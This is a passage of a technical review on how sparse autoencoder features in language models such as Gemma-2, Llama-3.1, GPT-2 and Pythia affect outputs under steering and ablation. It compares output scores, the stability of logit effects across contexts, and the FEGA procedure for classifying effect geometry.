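The rank has almost no effect on the output score. If a token has rank r and probability p, then r tokens, including itself, have probability at least p. Probabilities add up to 1, so r × p cannot exceed 1. The rank term therefore lowers the score by at most 1/V, which is about 0.000004 for Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. The quantity subtracted in the last step is also close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the output score is nearly equal to the highest probability that any of the 20 tokens reaches under strong steering.

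Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in the layers in between mostly score low on both. Most features have at least one score near zero, and only a few score high on both.

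Two examples show the contrast. A layer 8 feature whose readout consists of variants of "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no recognisable effect. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature whose readout consists of variants of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

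A few features have high values on both scores. One of them, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, has "contact" as its top readout token, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The word "lenses" is also among the 20 readout tokens, though lower, so the feature gets an output score of 0.215. Similarly, a feature for "long" produced "term", and one for "mission" produced "statement". In these cases, the readout includes the promoted token but ranks it below the word that usually precedes it.

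### Selecting features by output score

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies features that are good for steering. They steered the model on 50 openings such as "Studies indicate that" and counted how many of a feature's 20 readout tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. With all features included, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement. Within the later layers alone, filtering by output score raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so choosing later layers doesn't fully explain the gain.

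This test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. But the score comes from one prompt and the count from 50, so the test gives some evidence that features also promote their readout tokens in new contexts.

A less circular test used AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AXBENCH*. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that fails badly on one of them scores low overall. Wu and colleagues had found that SAE features were not competitive with other methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B:

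| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The improvement is about threefold over the scores that Wu and colleagues published. The rerun without selection scored higher than those, and the gain over the rerun is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher baseline. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. Selection by output score clearly helps,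 but probably by less than threefold.

A feature doesn't have to promote its readout tokens to be useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They compared the output score with a selection rule that ignores the readout altogether. The rule amplifies a feature, averages the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and picks the features that change this average most, in either direction. The steering scores, on AxBench's scale, were:

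| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The advantage over the output score is 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52.5%, which can't be the average of these figures and may come from averaging over individual SAEs. Their rule measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence but not which tokens it promotes, so a feature could pass the rule while promoting different tokens in every context.

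Their main question was whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then predict which new texts would activate it. Interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.298, meaning the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Interpretability had almost no relation to how much an SAE gained from feature selection, with a correlation of −0.07. A good description of when a feature is active is therefore weak evidence about how well it steers.

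### What a high output score leaves open

A high output score shows that at least one readout token becomes probable when the feature is strongly amplified after "In my experience,", but not that the whole logit effect keeps its direction across contexts. Suppose that steering raises the logit of "hair" by 5 in every context and also raises 100 other logits by 1 each, with a different hundred each time. The inner product of any two effects is 25 and the squared length of each is 125, so their cosine is 0.2. The probability of "hair" relative to an unaffected token rises by a factor of about 148 in every context. The feature would work well for steering towards "hair", but its effect cloud would be far from a directed ray.

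A low output score doesn't show that a feature's effects scatter, either. The "primary" feature might promote "school" in every prompt, and its effects could then form a ray that the readout misses. Or it might promote whatever usually follows "primary" in that context, such as "school" in one prompt and "election" in another. The output score is close to zero in both cases.

Adding ten times the activation of the most active feature is also a very large change, and effects can change direction with strength. Ablation is a useful check because it is a much smaller change. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features with coherent readouts in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. They paired each with a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent readout. Ablating the feature with the coherent readout changed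 the logit of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

This is consistent with the near-zero output scores in early layers, because a token with a probability of one in a million can gain one point of logit and still have a probability of only about three in a million. Liu and Deng also measured the absolute size of the change, so rises and falls count equally, and they used only one text per feature.

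Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, checked the sign of the effect. They chose features whose decoder directions are unusually close to the embedding of a single token. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these features caused a statistically significant drop in the matching token's logit in 178 of 208 layers. Ablations in late layers changed the output directly, while those in early layers disrupted the layers that followed.

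The result also depended on how the SAE was trained. With LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Features from two other SAE families had more lasting effects. Switching only the activation function reversed this difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect that the rest of the training recipe caused it. A feature's readout can therefore point clearly to one token even if the model hardly needs that feature to predict the token.

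### Two green features

A stricter test of token readouts is to check whether features with similar readouts have the same effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe a pair of features with similar readouts in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, part of Anthropic's May 2026 collection of preliminary interpretability results. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which differs from an SAE in what it reconstructs.

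A transcoder uses the input to an MLP block to predict what the block will add to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing an activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. Amplifying such a feature can therefore add a different vector at each of these layers, whereas amplifying an SAE feature adds one fixed direction at one layer. Because the residual stream sums what each layer adds, the feature's direct contribution to the logits comes from the sum of its decoder vectors.

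Goel and colleagues asked a model for the color of grass. Two features in its middle layers were active on the same prompt token. Both were active in similar texts, mostly code that mentions green, and the top tokens in both readouts were all related to green. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other did not change the answer. But when they asked for the hex value of green (the six-character code for a color on a web page), inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

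The second feature affects digits and letters in a color code, although its readout consists of words for green. It may also affect the grass question without changing the answer. For example, if the logit for "Green" is 6 higher than the logit for "Red" and inhibiting the feature reduces that gap by 2, the answer is still "Green". Goel and colleagues report which answers changed but not the logit effects, so we can't determine the angle between the feature's effects in the two prompts. The example does show that features with nearly identical readouts can have different effects.

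### Ranking a feature's downstream connections

Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the later features that each green feature influences. The green feature that matters for hex codes connects to features that predict the next digit of a color code or recognize the syntax for setting a color. The one that matters for grass connects to features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". These later features activate only above a threshold, so a green feature may have no effect on them unless the rest of the prompt has already brought them close to it. This would explain how the hex feature can be decisive in one prompt and make no visible difference in another.

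To find a feature's most important connections, they used a measure from Ameisen and colleagues. It starts from the virtual weight V between an earlier feature s and a later feature t. To get V, one adds up the decoder vectors through which s writes to the layers before t, and takes the inner product with the vector that t uses to read the residual stream. But two features can have a large virtual weight and never be active together, in which case the connection does nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply V by a factor based on the features' activations, aₛ and aₜ:

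weighted connection = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

The factor is the average activation of s, weighted by the activation of t on each token. For example, suppose s has activations 4, 0, 4 and 0 on four tokens. One later feature has activations 0, 3, 0 and 3 and a virtual weight of 2. It is never active on the same token as s, so its weighted connection is 0. Another later feature has activations 3, 0, 1 and 0 and a virtual weight of 0.5. Its average product with s is 4 and the average of aₜ is 1, so its weighted connection is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and it ranks first.

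Ameisen and colleagues warn that the weighting removes idle connections but also makes some extremely small virtual weights rank highly, because the features they connect are so often active together. The measure also handles inhibition poorly, and it covers only direct connections through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention. It gives one fixed list for each feature, averaged over many texts, which can include features that matter only in certain contexts.

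Goel and colleagues tested whether the lists help beyond the green example, using ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group have similar readouts and activate on similar texts, but inhibiting only one of them changes the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. They varied the information it received and the order of the candidates, placing the correct one in each position twice. The normalised rank of the correct feature is (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), which is 0 when the correct feature is ranked first and averages 0.5 for random guessing.

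| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the token readout | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the readout barely improved the ranking. Adding the downstream features helped more, but ten groups is a small sample. If each group counts equally, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 adds up to 0.76 over the ten groups. Moving the correct feature up one place in one group of three (0.5) and one group of five (0.25) would account for nearly all of it. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest. According to the collection's introduction, readers should treat its results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

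Goel and colleagues selected groups of features with similar readouts, so the readouts had little chance of distinguishing those features. The test therefore shows that downstream connections can help where readouts look alike, but it doesn't measure how often a readout is misleading for a randomly chosen feature.

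## Steering 300 features in each of four models

Checking whether a feature promotes its readout tokens uses only a few of the numbers in a logit effect. In June 2026, Duan compared the whole effects across contexts, for 300 features in each of four models. In the smallest model, steering with a feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction in every context. In the two largest, the direction differs greatly between contexts.

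### Earlier results with steering vectors

There was already reason to expect some variation. Much steering research computes steering vectors without an SAE, by running the model on examples with and without some behaviour and subtracting one average activation from the other.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) added such vectors to two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of two-option questions. They varied the steering strength and measured the difference between the two options' logits. On several sets, the vector shifted this difference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was A or B, or Yes or No, even though the training examples contained equal numbers of each.

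Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the same Llama model on 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

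According to *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), steering with one SAE feature could strengthen a value in the model's answers, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on the context.

If the gap sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks, the feature doesn't move the output along a directed ray. It may not do so even if the gap always moves in the expected direction, because the other logits could still change differently each time, as they could with a high output score.

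### Forty-eight pushes per feature

Duan cut Wikipedia text into contexts of 48 tokens and excluded features that are almost never or almost always active. For each remaining feature in the sample, the main measurement used 16 contexts where the feature is most active, 16 random contexts, and 16 where it is weakly active or inactive. At the last token of each context, Duan added the feature's decoder direction once (α = 1) and recorded the change in every logit.

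Adding a fixed amount avoids a problem with clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed strength. Clamping to 5 would amplify a feature whose strength is 2 but suppress one whose strength is 8, so the effect could change sign even if the later layers responded identically.

Contexts where the feature is inactive matter in practice, because people often steer with a feature that the prompt would not have activated. Because of them, these effect clouds are not directly comparable with clouds from ablation, which requires the feature to be active.

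For a feature with logit effects e₁, …, eₙ and average effect m, the two stability scores are

signed stability = average of cos(eᵢ, m)

absolute stability = average of |cos(eᵢ, m)|

Both are 1 for a perfect ray.

### From 0.88 in Pythia to 0.17 in Gemma

Duan then used a prediction model to rank features it had not been fitted on by how cleanly they should steer. Duan steered with a group of 25 to 32 features from the top of the ranking and another from the bottom, on Wikipedia text that had also played no part in the fitting. The table gives their absolute stability and the limits it places on how much of the normalised effects' energy lies along the average direction.

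| Model | Predicted clean | Predicted messy | Energy along the average direction (clean; messy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 77–88%; 64–80% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 37–61%; 29–54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 5–22%; 4–21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 3–17%; 5–21% |

The limits in the last column follow from the scores. The share of one normalised effect's energy along the average direction is its squared cosine with that direction, so the share for the whole cloud is the mean squared cosine. This is at least the square of the mean absolute cosine, and it is at most the mean absolute cosine because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger.

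The effects of steering a Pythia feature lie fairly close to a ray. A cosine of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees between an effect and the average. In GPT-2 the typical angle is about 55 degrees, so the effects share a clear common direction but vary a lot around it. In Gemma and Llama, at least 78% of the energy lies outside the average direction, even on the reading of the scores that most favors a single direction.

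A score of 0.2 is also less impressive than it looks, because each effect helps to form the average to which it is compared. Suppose n effects have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Their average has length 1/√n, and its inner product with each effect is 1/n, so every cosine is

(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n.

With 48 contexts, completely unrelated effects would therefore score 0.144. The held-out test drew on pools of 256 fresh contexts for Gemma and Llama, and if each feature's score came from all 256, unrelated effects would score 0.0625. Both models' absolute scores are above both values, but not far above 0.144, the value that applies if each feature's score came from 48 contexts.

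In GPT-2 and Pythia, the signed and absolute scores agree to three decimal places, so almost no effects point against the average. In Gemma, the signed scores are only 0.07 to 0.10, so many effects point against it. Unrelated effects over 48 contexts would have a higher signed score, about 0.13 after allowing for Gemma's unequal effect sizes. Either the held-out test used many more contexts per feature, or the effects in Gemma partly cancel.

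Effects could cancel because steering shifts all the logits by the same amount, upwards in some contexts and downwards in others, which wouldn't change the output probabilities. Duan's formula doesn't centre the effects, so it can't exclude this.

### What a comparison with the average misses

A low absolute score doesn't rule out an axis, even though Duan describes the score as a measure of one. If a feature's effects point in opposite directions along a line, they nearly cancel when averaged, and the resulting average may be mostly noise.

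For example, suppose 48 effects each have length 1, with 80% of their squared length along a shared line and the rest in a direction unique to each effect. If 24 point each way along the line, the shared part cancels and the absolute stability is 0.065. If the split is 26 to 22, the average lies partly along the line and the absolute stability is 0.68. The signed score is low in both cases. Comparing the effects with the leading eigenvector of the similarity matrix, instead of with their average, would detect the shared line in both cases.

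Intermediate scores are also ambiguous. A feature could have one direction of effect in the contexts where it is most active, a second in random contexts and a third in contexts where it is inactive, all perpendicular to each other. Every cosine with the average would then be 1/√3, or 0.577, in the middle of the range for GPT-2. A feature would score about the same if its effects shared one direction that held a third of their energy, and the other two thirds pointed in a different direction in every context. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a feature with three directions of effect from one whose effects can't be described by any small set of directions.

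Low scores are ambiguous too, because effects spaced evenly around a circle average to zero even though they all lie in a plane. The scores for Gemma and Llama show that few of the tested features have effects close to a directed ray. The effects of the other features could lie in a low-dimensional subspace or be diffuse.

### Predicting stability without steering

Duan mainly asked whether statistics that require no steering can predict which features will be stable. Some of these statistics describe how often and how strongly a feature is active, which other features are active with it, and the size and concentration of its token readout. Others describe the geometry of the SAE, such as the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between its decoder direction and the closest other decoder directions.

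A ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) combined the statistics. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability for features outside each training fold. The target is signed stability in every row except the last.

| Statistics used | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the feature is active | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
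| How strongly it is active | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| SAE geometry | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Token readout | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| All except activation strength | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The same, for absolute stability | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Geometry and the readout are better predictors than activation in all four models, but the best single predictor varies. It is crowding in GPT-2 and Pythia, encoder vector length in Gemma, and decoder vector length in Llama. In Pythia, more crowded features are less stable (correlation −0.36).

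Crowded features also seem easier to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Crowded features needed less steering in most of their Gemma-2 and Llama settings, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. Their explanation is that steering with a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. A feature could therefore be easy to steer with and still have inconsistent side effects, but no experiment has tested both properties on the same features, and Khan and colleagues looked only at refusal.

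In the held-out test, the predictions separated stable from unstable features in the two small models. The differences of 0.07 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in Pythia are far larger than chance would explain. In Llama the difference was 0.01, and in Gemma the group predicted to be cleaner scored lower. Neither of these two differences is statistically significant.

The ranking also favoured features that disturb few features in a later SAE relative to the size of their logit effect. This second aim may have weakened the ranking, though the ranking achieved it in both larger models. In Gemma, the clean group also had slightly higher signed stability (0.096 against 0.077), but both groups are so inconsistent that a user would gain little from choosing between them.

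### Why the models might differ

The four settings differ in several ways at once. We calculate the typical change per logit in the table by dividing the length of the average effect by the square root of the vocabulary size.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks after the steering point | 1 | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| SAE type | ReLU | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
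| Length of the logit effect | 33–38 | 3.5–3.8 | 34 | 13 |
| Typical change per logit | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Absolute stability | 0.80–0.88 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.21–0.22 |

Model size only partly fits the pattern. The two smallest models have the highest scores, but Llama-3.1-8B is about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B and no less consistent. Size also doesn't explain how the direction changes.

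The number of terms in the formula for the Jacobian depends on how many blocks follow the steering point. With one block left, as in Pythia, there is one context-dependent term besides the fixed one. Each further block doubles the total number of terms, so four blocks give 15 context-dependent terms and thirteen give 8,191. Many of these may be tiny, but the later layers have far more opportunities to change the direction of the steering effect in Gemma than in Pythia, which is close to the one-layer case.

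This is the most plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Duan steered each model at only one depth. Steering one model at several depths would be a better test. If depth is responsible, features near the end of Gemma should score much higher than those in the middle.

SAE type could explain the scores equally well, because both high-scoring models have ReLU SAEs, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is the main cause. First, once the contexts are chosen, steering uses only the decoder direction, so the activation function each SAE type is named after has no direct influence on the effect. Second, Hoang and colleagues ablated features at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that the effects rarely share one direction for any of the three SAE types they tested, including ReLU. Dictionary size matters little in Llama, where an SAE with four times as many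 features had absolute scores of 0.21 to 0.26.

### Whether a step of one is too small

A step of one unit is small compared with the strengths ordinarily used for steering. The post *Easily Evaluate SAE Steered Models with EleutherAI* gives an example at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with a strength of 240, twice the highest activation of a feature for dogs. At the same layer, Khan and colleagues found that none of 100 features raised the refusal rate by ten points at strength 1, and that most needed a strength of 2 to 5 to do so.

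However, a small step should not by itself make the effects point in different directions, because to first order the steering strength changes only their length. The effect sizes also don't match the stability scores. GPT-2 has by far the smallest effects but the second-highest stability, and Gemma's effects are about as long as Pythia's.

Small steps could still distort the measurements through rounding. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. That gap is about the size of the typical logit change in Gemma and larger than the typical change in Llama. If Duan ran these models in bfloat16, rounding errors could make up a large part of the measured effects. These errors would mostly vary between contexts, so they would lower the stability scores.

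Steering at several strengths would show whether rounding error affects the scores, because the true effect grows with the step while the rounding error stays about the same. In GPT-2 the stable group scored 0.603 at strengths 0.5 and 1 and 0.604 at strength 2, so rounding isn't a problem there. Duan reports no such test for Gemma or Llama.

One result from Llama makes the test worth doing. Llama's decoder vectors vary in length, so adding one unit steers more strongly with some features than with others. Vector length correlated with effect size at 0.73, as expected, but also with stability at 0.37, which a purely linear response would not produce. Rounding could explain this, but so could a real difference between features with long and short vectors. Effect size does not fully explain stability, because when Duan removed the part that effect size, step size and activation strength could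 account for, the remaining statistics still predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.37. The paper has a single author, and an independent run in 32-bit precision at several strengths would make the low scores for the larger models much more convincing.

Even with perfect arithmetic, stability at a strength of one unit may not carry over to the strengths people use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that the effect of a larger change also depends on how the slope of the model's response varies along the way. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which amplifies features related to the tower, the best steering strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activation. The useful range was narrow, and one strength that worked across prompts was hard to find.

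## How the 2026 Gemma study classifies effect clouds

Duan's low stability scores for Gemma do not show whether a feature's effects share a small subspace or scatter. In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues published Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), a procedure for telling these cases apart. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts, compare the directions of the logit effects, and apply a fixed series of tests to the effect cloud. The first test the cloud passes determines the feature's label.

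### The model and its three SAEs

The study uses Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, activations of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The SAEs read the residual stream after layer 12. Layer numbers start at 0, so 13 of the 26 layers remain after this point.

All three SAEs come from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark with its own collection of SAEs, and each has 65,536 features. They differ in how they keep most features inactive. The ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active features low. The TopK SAE, like those of Gao and colleagues, limits the number of active features at each position. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies its limit to a whole batch of positions, so some positions can use more features than others. Its training also requires the early part of the dictionary to give a usable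 reconstruction on its own. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same data, in the same order and with the same hyperparameters, as the benchmark's other SAEs, which makes the comparison between types fairer.

Anyone repeating the study also has to choose a sparsity level. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the collection has six levels for each SAE type, numbered from 0 (the sparsest) to 5. Hoang and colleagues specify level 0 for the ReLU SAE in their numerical checks.

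The paper's code repository, *FEGA* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), splits the procedure into six phases. Measuring the effects requires a GPU, but the later phases, which analyse the shape of the cloud, run on an ordinary processor from saved files. A reader who has measured the effects once can therefore try other tests without repeating the GPU step. The repository doesn't include the measured effects.

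### Two runs per context

For one feature in one context, the measurement goes as follows:

1. Take the activation h at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Pass it through the SAE to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction h̄. The feature must be active here.
2. Put h̄ in place of h at that position, run the remaining blocks, and record the vector that comes out of the final normalisation, just before the output matrix.
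3. Set the feature's strength a to zero and decode again, which gives h̄ − ad. Run the remaining blocks from there and record the same vector.
4. Subtract the vector recorded in step 2 from the one recorded in step 3. The difference is δ, a list of 2,304 numbers.
5. Multiply δ by the output matrix U. The result, Uδ, is the logit effect.

A positive entry in Uδ means that removing the feature raises that token's logit, so the feature had been lowering it. Subtracting in the other order would reverse the sign of every effect in the cloud but leave the cosines, and therefore the labels, unchanged.

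FEGA stops at Uδ, so its measurement leaves out Gemma's soft cap on the logits but keeps the final normalisation. The cap complicates linear reasoning. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a geometric formula for the largest effect of an intervention was off by a median of 28% in Gemma-2, compared with 2.1–5.6% in models without a cap. The cap accounted for most, but not all, of the difference. The final normalisation also bends the logits' path.

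### Why the baseline is the reconstruction

Write e for the SAE's error in a context, so that h = h̄ + e. If only the ablated run started from the reconstruction, the change at the SAE would be

(h̄ − ad) − h = −ad − e.

The error can be larger than the feature's contribution. Suppose the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2, and the error is (2, −1). Removing the feature should change the activation by (−1.2, −1.6), but this comparison also removes the error, so the change is (−3.2, −0.6), about 43 degrees from the correct direction. Because the error differs from context to context, the effects would vary in direction even if the later layers did nothing to them.

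Starting both runs from the same activation avoids this, whether that activation is the reconstruction or the original. Bricken and colleagues started from the original, as do Hoang and colleagues in a separate experiment where they remove whole sets of features and measure how often the model still answers correctly.

The two valid baselines pass different activations to the later layers. To first order, one measures −aJ(h̄)d and the other −aJ(h)d, where J is the Jacobian at the starting activation. The model would not have produced the reconstruction by itself, and the later blocks may respond to it somewhat differently. FEGA's labels therefore describe how features act in a model running on SAE output at one position. Hoang and colleagues don't report labels for the other baseline, so it is unknown how much the choice of baseline affects them.

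### Comparing effects without storing the logits

The study then divides each logit effect by its length and computes the cosine between every pair. With 64 contexts, this gives a 64 × 64 similarity matrix K. Nearly all of the tests use only K.

Storing 64 logit effects takes 16.4 million numbers per feature. Storing the 64 vectors δ takes about 147,000, and they are enough, because the inner product of two logit effects is

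(Uδ₁) · (Uδ₂) = δ₁ᵀ G δ₂, where G = UᵀU.

G, the Gram matrix of U, has 2,304 rows and columns and is the same for all features and contexts. Suppose a model has two coordinates and three tokens, and the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then G has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. For δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), the logit effects are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their inner product is 1, which is the off-diagonal entry of G, and their cosine is 0.5. Leaving out G would wrongly give 0, the cosine of δ₁ and δ₂ themselves.

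Hoang and colleagues checked the shortcut on eight features with eight contexts each. The largest discrepancy, in a cosine, was about 0.00000009. This shows that the algebra is implemented correctly, but it is little evidence that δ is accurate, because both calculations start from the same model outputs. For this check, the model ran in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that raised doubts about Duan's results for the larger models. In that format, a coordinate between 2 and 4 can change only in steps of about 0.016. If the main runs also used bfloat16, a weak feature's δ could be mostly rounding error.

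The filter for negligible effects wouldn't catch rounding errors. It discards a context only if the logit effect is shorter than 10⁻¹², which in practice means the two runs agree exactly. Any other effect enters the cloud at full weight, so rounding errors could make the cloud look more diffuse than it is.

### One direction, or one line

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the normalised effects. The first test is for a directed ray, and its score is the mean pairwise cosine:

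C = (sum of all off-diagonal entries of K) / (n(n − 1)).

A cloud with C of at least 0.80 is labeled a "directed ray". If every pair of effects had a cosine of exactly 0.80, any two would be 37 degrees apart, and each would be about 27 degrees from their average. On Duan's scale, which compares each effect with the average, the threshold corresponds to roughly 0.89. The better group of Pythia features scored 0.88, so a typical feature in that group would fall just below the threshold.

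A cloud that fails goes on to the axis test, which has two conditions. The leading direction must hold at least 80% of the energy, and at least 15% of the contexts must lie on each side of it. To find the sides, take the eigenvector q of K with the largest eigenvalue λ. The components of the n effects along the leading direction are the entries of

s = Kq / √λ.

The smaller of the two groups, positive or negative entries, has to make up 15% of the contexts.

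These thresholds leave a gap. Suppose 64 effects lie almost exactly on one line, and some of them point the opposite way from the rest:

| Effects pointing the opposite way | Mean pairwise cosine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.00 to 0.82 | Directed ray |
| 4 to 6 | 0.76 to 0.65 | One-dimensional diffuse |
| 7 to 9 | 0.60 to 0.51 | Mixture of two opposite directions, if the fit accepts it |
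| 10 to 32 | 0.46 to −0.02 | Axis |

"One-dimensional diffuse" is one of the fallback labels for clouds that pass none of the tests. A cloud with 4 to 6 reversed effects gets this label because it has too many reversed effects for a ray and too few for an axis, and the reversed group is below the 10% minimum for a separate direction in a mixture. The name is a poor fit here, since the effects don't scatter at all.

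### Several separate directions

The third test looks for bundles. It fits a von Mises-Fisher mixture, a model for arrows of length 1 that plays the same role as a mixture of bell curves for ordinary numbers. Each bundle r has a central direction μᵣ, a concentration κᵣ that is high when the arrows lie close to μᵣ, and a share πᵣ of the cloud. The density at an arrow v is

p(v) = Σ πᵣ c(κᵣ) exp(κᵣ μᵣ · v),

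where c(κᵣ) is a constant that makes each bundle's density integrate to 1. This is the only test that needs the full logit effects, because the fit has to place the central directions in the space of all tokens.

Hoang and colleagues fit one, two, three and four bundles to every cloud, with four starting points for each number. They choose between the numbers with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and charges for every parameter:

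BIC = −2 log(likelihood) + (number of parameters) × log n.

The study selects the fit with the lowest value. A second bundle adds about 256,000 parameters, one for nearly every token, but it can lower the value even with only 64 data points, because a tighter fit in so many dimensions greatly raises the likelihood. By a rough calculation, a second bundle lowers the value for a cloud of 64 contexts once it reduces the energy left unexplained by the central directions by about 6%. For a cloud of eight contexts, the reduction has to be about 23%.

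The winning fit must also have more than one bundle. Each bundle must have a share of at least 10%, be the best match for at least two contexts, and have a mean pairwise cosine of at least 0.70. The average of these cosines, weighted by share, must exceed the mean cosine of the whole cloud by at least 0.10.

The last condition is that the grouping of contexts must be stable. The authors draw eight subsets, each containing 80% of the contexts, refit the mixture to each, and compare the resulting grouping with the one from the full fit. They measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The index must average at least 0.80 over the eight subsets.

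Effects spread evenly around a circle show why this condition is necessary. If the circle is cut into four quarters, the mean pairwise cosine is about 0.80 within each quarter but close to zero for the whole circle. The quarters meet all the other conditions for bundles. But the position of the cuts is arbitrary, so a refit should put them somewhere else, and the two groupings should disagree.

If the winning fit fails any condition, the procedure does not label the feature a mixture, and it does not try fewer bundles. A feature with two clear bundles and one stray effect could therefore miss the mixture label if the fit that gives the stray effect its own bundle has the best BIC.

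### A shared subspace

Clouds that get this far may still lie in a small subspace. Here the eigenvalues of K come in, each as a share of their total, with the largest first: p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. For a subspace of k dimensions, four quantities have to clear their thresholds:

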